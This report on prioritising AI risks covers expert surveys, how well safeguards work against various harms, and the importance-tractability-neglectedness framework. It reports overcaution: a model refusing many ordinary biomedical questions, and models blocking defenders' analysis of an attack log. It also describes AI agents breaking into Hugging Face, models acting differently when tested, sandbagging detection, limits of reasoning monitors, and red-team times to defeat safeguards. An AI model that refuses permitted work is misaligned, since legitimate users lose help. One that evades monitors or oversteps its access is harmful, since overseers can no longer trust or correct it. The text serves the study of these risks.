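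Experts also had no agreed baseline for counting harms. One gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die. A researcher could count all those deaths, or only the extra ones compared with a costly blood test that the same patients might not have received. Similarly, Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post announcing the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of harm instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, experts may be attributing to AI some harms that would have happened anyway.

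The results can't be added up because categories such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from 18 risks of at least 10% each that disaster is nearly certain. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and one event could account for several of the 18.

### Experts and forecasters

The panel consists of people who work on AI risk, and people who think a risk is serious are more likely to work on it. Some nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' suggestions. Of these, 163 completed the survey, and those who were more worried may have been more likely to respond. Each expert rated only risks in their own field. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

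The study also reports means, which a minority of high estimates can raise. If three quarters of experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the rest give it 40%, the mean is almost 11%, though most experts consider it very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level.

Forecasting tournaments, which ask participants for probabilities of future events, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, compared with their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Much of this gap must come from how catastrophe was defined, since one of the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people. Some of it probably also comes from who was asked. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities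 than did superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

Forecasts from platforms with looser definitions are a closer comparison. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with these forecasts "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because 2% and 20% would count as consistent, and a government might respond to them very differently. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, including dam safety guidelines. That argument would be much stronger if "catastrophe" meant a million deaths and nothing else.

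### Why the fall under mitigation is not tractability

Pragmatic mitigations reduced the chance of catastrophe by almost the same proportion for dangerous capabilities (44%) and false information (45%). The fall in percentage points was larger for dangerous capabilities, at about 10 compared with about 6, but that risk also started higher, at 21.5% compared with 12.8%. The larger fall therefore does not show that dangerous capabilities are the more tractable problem.

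Proportional falls differ for other risks. Environmental harm fell by only about 29%, from 17% to 12%, while competitive dynamics fell by 58%. The larger fall for competitive dynamics is surprising, because companies and countries in a race have strong reasons not to slow down. One likely explanation is that the scenario assumes organisations and governments are making an effort, and competition is dangerous largely because it discourages that effort.

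Tractability also concerns what a given increase in effort achieves, but the scenario doesn't specify how much effort increases. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because a specific budget might have anchored the experts' answers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a licensing system, and each may have imagined more effort for some risks than for others. Experts may also have credited work already under way. The study did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a large fall could reflect either a cheap and effective fix or a very ambitious imagined programme.

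### A survey of national security experts

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published a second survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Of the 111 people surveyed, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. When asked for the three greatest threats that advanced AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI followed, at 39% each.

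These percentages are much higher than the Delphi panel's, probably in part because the categories are broader. Misuse by adversaries, for example, could include most of what the Delphi study divides among weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. The rankings are more informative than the percentages. Deliberate disinformation ranked second in one survey and third in the other. Among AI-enabled information operations, the IST respondents were most concerned about a fairly new kind, in which systems run and adapt influence campaigns by themselves, faster than anyone can respond.

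Neither list of concerns measures expected harm, but respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey also estimated some probabilities. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Estimates were much lower for catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths caused by AI. 40% of respondents gave it a chance of 5% or more by 2050, so the median was below 5%, over a period about five times as long as the Delphi study's. Many respondents evidently think people could lose control of an AI system without millions of deaths.

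The IST survey also has biases. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and all the participants were based in the United States. The answer options always appeared in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

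Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents also expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of problems such as loss of control and the theft of AI models and weapons designs. The unpatched server in the hospital example would be such a failure. A ranking of harms can miss a cause like this because it contributes a little to many harms without being listed as one.

Both surveys are already somewhat out of date. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. One panellist expected that by 2030 leading models would reliably complete tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours. In November 2026 METR reported a task length of 27 hours, though at a success rate of only 50%. The IST survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

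## For which dangers do safeguards work?

The Delphi study left open which measures would reduce each danger. Safeguards against malicious users depend largely on whether a developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is easiest for biological weapons, harder for hacking and hardest for persuasion. Emotional harm and loss of control can happen without a malicious user, so developers have to change the product or monitor the model instead of screening requests.

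### Biological misuse

Hardly anyone with an innocent purpose needs detailed help making a biological weapon, so developers can apply safeguards in the conversation itself. They can train the model to refuse and add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic built to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses little computing screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check, which can block the answer. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one adds only a little computing. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system.

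Nearly all of those flags are probably false alarms. The system flags about 500 conversations in every million, so if one in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, at least 499 of those flagged would be harmless. Anthropic can accept this because the filter leaves the other 999,500 conversations alone, and because missing the dangerous one could be disastrous.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. None found a single technique that produced detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's weapons questions. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, though, and expert testers defeated an earlier two-stage version after a lot of effort.

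Independent evidence comes from AISI, which tested two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But a determined expert could still do this in about a day, and AISI has eventually defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The test measured whether a model would answer, not whether the answer was accurate or a novice could use it.

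Strict filters can block legitimate questions from people who work in biology or medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly 7,000 ordinary questions. It refused 17% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 20% of questions about research papers and 99.4% of requests to diagnose a rare disease. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none of these. Fable 5's refusals on the licensing questions were mostly in basic science. The other three models all correctly answered 83% of the licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so difficulty was not the reason. Okonkwo and colleagues did not establish the cause, and more neutral wording recovered only 9% of the refused diagnoses.

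These refusals are compatible with a rate of 0.05% on real traffic, because most people don't ask about biology. If one conversation in 200 were about medical science, a filter that blocked a tenth of those would block only 0.05% of all conversations. A filter can therefore be a serious obstacle for a doctor even if the general public never notices it. Another possible explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards differ from the ones Cunningham and colleagues tested.

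Some models separate dangerous requests from harmless ones much better than others. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models were asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins (76%) but far fewer harmless sequences (7%). Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Even refusing the toxins had a drawback here, because the task was itself a safety check.

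### Cyberattack

A request for help with hacking reveals much less about a person's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could be a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to exploit them. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli argue in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that refusing by default does little harm in most areas of AI safety, but that in security the people asking are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

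Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

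Developers have responded by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how OpenAI began to rely less on restricting its models and more on verifying their users. By August it had a model for vetted defenders, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, this model responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a version of Sol without the surrounding cyber filters, but it still responded to only 2%, so most of the refusals evidently come from how OpenAI trained the model.

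Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more proof for more dangerous work. For defensive work such as analysing malware, an individual has to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Only organisations can get access for offensive testing. A company's own testing team has to document its security programme and the testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications to test systems such as power grids.

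In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on requests for defensive access within two days and for offensive testing within two weeks, though high demand was causing delays. Two days is a long time for a company already under attack, so vetting mostly helps defenders who applied beforehand. Safeguards may also still block some legitimate work by approved users. OpenAI's percentages measure how much help vetted defenders get, not how many criminals the vetting keeps out. A criminal who steals an approved account could get the same help, which is presumably why Anthropic also sets rules for how members log in.

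Developers also give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, so that they could repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

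Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of such software and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers don't announce every fix. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

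In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes details of individual flaws when the agreed period of secrecy ends, which answers part of the objection, but the low patch rate is still a problem.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, opposes restrictions and would make strong hacking models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it, while attackers are unlikely to rely on closely monitored models. This argument is strongest for companies that repair their own code. For example, Anthropic's customers used a public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities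 in three weeks. The argument is weaker for volunteer projects, which already have more known flaws than they can fix, so another way to find flaws might help attackers first.

### Manipulation

Safeguards against manipulation can't rely much on what a text says. The same leaflet against a new tax is ordinary campaigning when a political party signs it and part of an influence operation when a foreign government posts it from a thousand fake accounts. A model that refused to write such leaflets would be of little use to charities, advertisers and politicians, and the foreign government could still write them without AI.

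People who can see more than one piece of text therefore have to act. A developer can monitor whether one customer is producing hundreds of comments in different voices. A social media platform can look for accounts that appear at the same time and post the same things, and lawmakers can require political advertisers to identify themselves. But monitoring intrudes on privacy, and a platform may remove real people who simply agree with one another.

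Developers can take some measures against the more blatant manipulative tactics. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers distinguish persuasion with facts and evidence from manipulation that exploits people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Models were most manipulative when the researchers told them to be, so a developer could train a model to refuse such instructions and then check whether the tactics became rarer. Such training would do little to stop someone who asked for a well-written, one-sided argument.

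The studies measured the danger but did not test safeguards. They found that a model's success at manipulating people in one area did not predict its success in another, so a safeguard that works for investment advice needs separate testing for health. AISI found that small open models could rival much larger ones after training for persuasion, so withholding the most capable models would do little to solve the problem.

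### Emotional harm

Developers have more control over emotional harm. They decide how much their training rewards sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users instead of being truthful), whether a companion chatbot urges people to keep talking, and how it responds to someone in distress. Most users also have little reason to try to bypass these safeguards.

The burden falls on the many people who value these products. In a representative AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service. During one outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many posts during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, but their reactions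 suggest that suddenly taking a companion away could hurt the people a developer wants to protect. A gradual change might be safer.

AISI's figures show how many people are exposed, but not which changes would help them. A company could find out by randomly assigning its users to different versions of its chatbot and tracking their wellbeing for several months, but it may not want to learn that a less engaging version is healthier.

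### Loss of control

The main safeguards against loss of control are testing a model before people rely on it and watching what it does afterwards. Much of the burden falls on the developer, whose own research slows down.

Testing works only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. AISI looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) in more than 2,700 records of its past tests. It found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI also had models underperform on purpose to test its detection methods. The methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complex task.

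Oversight has similar limits. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated its test environments and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the reasoning the model writes as it works and alert security staff to risky actions.

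OpenAI gave no figures for how much misbehaviour these monitors catch. AISI warns that more capable models might do complicated work while writing down fewer of their steps, leaving monitors less to check. A few weeks before OpenAI announced these measures, its oversight failed to prevent its own agents, which did not include Astra, from breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-based detection system, so a potential victim's defences can help even when the developer's fail.

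### Open-weight models and time to adapt

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor conversations, ban users or fix a weakness in every copy, and users can often reverse the refusal training. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of two leading open-weight models.

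Oathout and colleagues, whose employer Scale AI sells safety testing, tested six models on 1,849 hacking-related misuse prompts. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. The leading closed models all stayed below 16%, and two of them stayed below 1%. An AI judge graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights, helped with offensive hacking in government tests without resistance.

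Some measures still work after a model is openly released. A platform can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts, and a hospital can patch its software against an exploit whoever wrote it. Developers may also be able to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI has seen early evidence for this method, but it is unclear how well it works in practice.

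Safeguards on closed models are still useful because they give defenders time to adapt. UK AISI calls this an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn about a capability and when malicious users can use it in practice. In cyber, this period has been getting shorter. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

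Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would match it between August and November, though UK AISI cautioned that the past gap does not predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. In July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest frontier models. Defenders therefore had at least three months to prepare.

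How much those months help depends on how fast people can act. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a few months should be enough to fix many of them. But judging by Anthropic's 12% figure, much of the time goes unused, and a hospital still has to install each patch. Preparing for a pandemic takes longer, since a country cannot build a vaccine factory in a few months. The same delay therefore improves safety less in biology than in cyber, even though biological filters are the stronger safeguard.

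### Hard, or little tried?

More capable models are not necessarily harder to misuse. AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with how well the models withstood attacks. They found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. The R² alone is not enough to establish this, because the unexplained 90% of the variance includes measurement error and every other difference between the models. AISI's comparison of two recent models on biological misuse is better evidence. Experts needed very different amounts of time to defeat the two models' safeguards. The danger was the same and both models were near the frontier, so the developers' effort is a likely explanation.

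If safeguards improve with the effort put into them, a danger can look intractable because few people have worked on it. AISI found that a model with strong protection against biological misuse was much easier to misuse in other ways. Neglect probably explains some of this difference, since companies have built extra filters specifically for weapons. Other kinds of misuse are also harder to prevent, because a strict filter blocks more legitimate work in those fields.

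In cybersecurity, more work on refusals would achieve little, because OpenAI has already trained a model that turns down almost every advanced hacking request. More staff and money could help with the remaining difficulties, which are identifying defenders quickly and getting patches installed. Better text filters probably won't do much against manipulation, however much developers spend on them, but monitoring by platforms might still help.

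Emotional harm seems more neglected than difficult to prevent. The developer controls the product, no attacker is adapting to the safeguards, and developers could learn from a trial within months whether a change helps. Loss of control is fundamentally harder to prevent because a model that passes every test might still behave differently in use, so developers can spend far more on prevention without knowing how much safer they have become.

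## How can growth, severity and tractability be combined into one ranking?

A funder with one grant to give has to weigh growth, severity and tractability together. Filters against biological weapons protect against enormous harm, but AI companies already pay for them. Hardly anyone has studied what makes companion chatbots safer, though safer chatbots would probably save fewer lives than the filters. The best-known way to compare such problems is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which estimates how much good one more dollar would do on each.

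### Origin

According to the wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 while working on GiveWell Labs, a project of GiveWell, which recommends charities. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder of AI safety research. GiveWell (2013) planned to ask what each problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. It was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for their importance and tractability. A first look at a cause took about 20 hours, and GiveWell expected the answers to be judgement calls.

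Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a similar idea mathematically in late 2014. He modelled research on problems of unknown difficulty and found that the value of one more dollar was *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having a solution a year earlier, *z* is the total spent so far and *k* measures how readily money turns into a chance of success. He noticed that these three quantities matched the factors GiveWell was already using informally. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later rated AI safety problems, such as detecting hidden abilities in models, on all three factors.

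### The derivation

Let *p*(*R*) be the share of a problem that people have solved once they have spent *R* on it, and let *I* be the harm they would avoid by solving all of it. One more dollar increases the share by *p*′(*R*), the slope of the curve at the current level of spending. Its value is therefore

*I* × *p*′(*R*)

Multiplying and dividing by *R* gives three factors:

*I* × [*R* × *p*′(*R*)] × 1/*R*

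*I* is importance, 1/*R* is neglectedness, and the term in brackets is tractability, *T*. If *T* is 0.2, spending 1% more solves about 0.2% of the problem.

This split is algebra, so it works for any smooth curve, but *T* stays constant as spending rises only when returns are logarithmic, with *p*(*R*) equal to a constant plus *T* × ln *R*. Each doubling of spending then solves the same additional share of the problem, about 14% if *T* is 0.2. If returns follow some other curve, an estimate of tractability holds only for the level of spending it is based on.

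Returns to spending are plausibly close to logarithmic in a field with many separate problems. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and all thirty are about equally useful to solve. If people start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each batch does about as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much.

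Cotton-Barratt tested how far logarithmic returns depend on the order in which people work on problems. In one of his models, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, the value of another dollar would halve when total spending rose from 1,000 units to 2,000. When he assumed that people worked on all the problems at once, that value fell only by a factor of 1.4. He also warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and work on some AI dangers has only just begun.

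In an entirely new field, *R* is zero and the formula gives the first dollar infinite value, which is absurd. Some problems also have increasing returns. If nine in ten companies that make DNA to order check what customers order, someone who wants a dangerous sequence can go to the tenth. Persuading the last company to check may then be worth more than persuading the first five. The wiki entry describes a newer framework by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that allows for increasing returns. It replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how much existing work raises or lowers the value of additional work.

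### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. Importance is in arbitrary points of harm, and spending is in millions of dollars.

| Danger | Importance | Tractability | Spending | Value of another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 100 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Manipulation | 40 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Manipulation, if less tractable | 40 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.08 |

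Cyberattack is the more important and more tractable problem, but in the first comparison the next million does four times as much good against manipulation because so little money goes there. That comparison assumes the tractability of manipulation is 0.1. The two problems are equal at 0.025, and below that cyberattack ranks first. Few people have tested safeguards against manipulation, so nobody knows its tractability that precisely, and a careful funder could defend either order.

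Cotton-Barratt's model helps show what such a drop in tractability would mean. It defines tractability as *P*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the amount already spent on a problem and *P* is the chance of solving it by the time total spending reaches *y*. Because of the logarithm, a problem that needs 1,000 times the money already spent is a third as tractable as one that needs ten times as much. For difficulty alone to reduce tractability from 0.1 to 0.02, the money needed would have to rise from ten times the present total to 100,000 times. A fivefold fall in the chance that the problem is soluble at all would have the same effect. That chance is therefore the main thing to argue about, and it is very uncertain for loss of control.

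The ranking in the last column applies only to the next $1 million spent. If returns are logarithmic and the first two rows are right, the best way to divide the whole $210 million is in proportion to importance times tractability. Cyberattack would then get $175 million and manipulation $35 million, which is three and a half times manipulation's current budget.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says the framework can guide an individual researcher, but warns that if a whole research community dropped every problem that already had people working on it, those problems would soon be neglected. It also warns that people give neglectedness too much weight because it is the easiest factor to estimate, and that they dismiss a problem as crowded without multiplying by the other two factors. In the example, cyberattack gets 20 times as much money as manipulation and still ranks higher in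 one of the two cases.

### Objections

One common mistake is to count neglectedness twice. Many people call a problem tractable if a given sum achieves a lot, but a sum achieves more in a neglected field, so that judgement already includes neglectedness. In the example, another million solves 1% of the manipulation problem and 0.1% of the cyber problem. Someone who calls those figures "tractability" and then divides by spending again will conclude that manipulation is 80 times as good a use of money, when it is only four times as good. Defining tractability as the progress made by a *proportional* increase in spending avoids this, as does leaving neglectedness out and multiplying importance by progress per dollar.

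That second remedy leads to a more basic complaint that the three-way split is unnecessary. A funder who can estimate directly what a programme would achieve should do so. If a hospital group knows that $2 million would give every site offline backups, it doesn't need to work out what the world spends on cybersecurity. The split is more useful early on, when a funder knows roughly how big a problem is and who is working on it but has no particular project in mind. It also helps two funders who give manipulation very different scores see whether they disagree about the harm, the remedies or the existing budget.

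Tractability is still the vaguest of the three factors, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Cotton-Barratt replies that errors about difficulty matter less than errors about scale, because the logarithm shrinks them. This is much less reassuring for AI dangers, where people disagree about whether a solution exists, than for problems that people will probably solve eventually.

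Another objection is that a problem may be neglected because capable people looked at it and gave up. Entrepreneurs, for example, don't usually treat heavy investment in an industry as a reason to stay away. If others gave up, that is evidence that the problem is hard, but it belongs in the estimate of tractability, and a funder has to find out whether they did. Sometimes the people who could pay for the work have little reason to, as with trials of less engaging companion chatbots. Neglect of that kind is little evidence of whether a trial would work.

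### Adding growth

None of the three factors depends on when the danger arrives. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added timing by comparing safety work for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with work for human-level AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value of work on each case is the chance of that case, times the relevance of work done today, divided by all the resources people will put in before human-level AI arrives. If it arrives early, others have less time to help, so each contribution counts for more.

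He asked colleagues for estimates and used the medians. They thought the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the early case would receive a tenth as many resources. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so in this model work on the early case was about three times as valuable. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more people later, and it made work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 in the first model would have reversed its result.

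A simpler way to include growth is to multiply the value of a grant by the chance that the work is finished before the capability crosses its threshold. That chance depends on how long the work takes and how soon the capability will cross the threshold. A funder can estimate the crossing date from the capability's doubling time, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Models mastered eight-hour cyber tasks after about eight months instead of the predicted 23, so an 18-month project that seemed likely to finish in time would have finished about ten months late.

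Faster growth can lower a project's score, because it makes the work more likely to be late, but it also makes delay more harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyber project has a 90% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and 30% if it starts next year. For a manipulation project, the chances are 90% and 80%. With the example's values of 0.10 for cyber and 0.40 for manipulation, a funder with a single grant should choose manipulation, which scores 0.36 against 0.09 for cyber. A funder with one grant this year and another next year should fund cyber first, which gives a total of 0.41 (0.09 + 0.32), compared with 0.39 (0.36 + 0.03) for the opposite order.

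In this example, the grant for the fast-growing cyber danger comes first, although it does a quarter as much good as the other grant, because the other grant would do almost as much good later. If the cyber project were so slow that it would probably miss the deadline even if it started today, the danger's rapid growth would be a reason to fund something quicker, such as backups.

This adjustment gives late work no value, which underrates some projects. A tool that patches software faster is still useful after criminals have a capable model, although a test meant to inform the decision to release that model is not much use by then.

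### What researchers think $10 million would buy

In practice, the numbers in a ranking usually come from experts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research. The experts rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The study multiplied the two mean ratings to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

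Because $10 million is a fixed sum, the tractability rating already includes crowding, and O'Brien and colleagues rightly did not multiply by neglectedness as well. These areas came out on top:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
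| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Most of these areas would help people detect a danger rather than stop it, perhaps because a small team can finish a better test in two years. The order within the table means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. The survey's 546 ratings were spread over 105 areas, and 29 areas received too few to rank.

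The experts also had some reason to give high ratings because, like the Delphi panel, they were rating subjects they had chosen to work on. O'Brien and colleagues recruited them largely from researchers who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate areas they knew. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions.

The survey cannot show whether cyberattack should rank above manipulation, because it left out governance and social research, which covers much of what might work against influence operations, and combined persuasion and deception in one item. The scores are also a poor substitute for the factors in the formula, since "strongly agree" counts as 5 whether a solution would save a thousand lives or a billion.

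Some areas scored well on importance but not on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting two to five years. A low tractability score for these areas therefore means that $10 million is too little, but $100 million might achieve a great deal.

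### Important but hard

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, found a similar pattern in an agenda from Irregular and the research organisation RAND. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, seven others estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The researchers then calculated

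*cost-effectiveness* = *importance* / (*effort* × (*existing efforts* + 1))

This is a version of the three-factor framework, with effort as the opposite of tractability and the number of existing projects in place of money. Adding 1 to that number counts the new project and avoids dividing by zero.

The resulting rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness have little in common. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model's parameters while it runs, ranked fourth for importance with 42.73 points, but its cost-effectiveness was only 0.02. An online hub of security guides and training materials had the highest cost-effectiveness, 2.29, but only 8.75 points for importance. Only one of the original proposals, methods for auditing the security of AI companies and systems, was in the top ten for both. Gekker and colleagues count a second, a way to manage the risks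 of AI agents, but their own scores place it eleventh for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out.

Part of the difference between the lists comes from the scale. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how they had described the ratings to the experts. This is more realistic than treating a 5 as slightly better than a 4, but it gives each expert a lot of influence. In a panel of ten, one expert who changes a 4 to a 5 raises the mean by nine points, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth.

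Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and standards for security testing and methods for auditing both scored near the top for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and had independent reviewers check for bias. It is a reason for caution about those two items, but not about confidential computing, which O'Brien's experts also rated as important (4.57) and less tractable (3.43). Experts in both studies also rated preventing a model from copying itself out as important but less tractable. This agreement is more convincing than either ranking alone because the two groups used different formulas.

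A funder who always picked the most cost-effective item would build the hub and might never fund the hardware. That is sensible for someone with $1 million, but a government could pay for both, and hardware takes long enough to develop that waiting may mean missing the deadline.

A danger can have low tractability for one funder and high tractability for another, because not every problem is short of research money. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026), with contributors from 13 countries, set out research needs for several dangers. For cyber misuse these include harder tests and faster patching, and for mental health they include real-world trials with a gradual release, as for a new medicine. For sexual images of children and fake nudes, however, they consider the science comparatively mature. That area still lacks common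 standards, companies that adopt the tools, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A law or an industry standard might therefore achieve much more there than another research grant.

### Counting the money

The hard part of measuring neglectedness is deciding which money to count. It should otherwise be the easiest factor to measure, because it is a sum of money. O'Brien and colleagues report that in a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $40 million across 21 areas of AI safety research, or just under $2 million per area on average. Two of those areas were experiments on models that fake good behaviour in training and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks.

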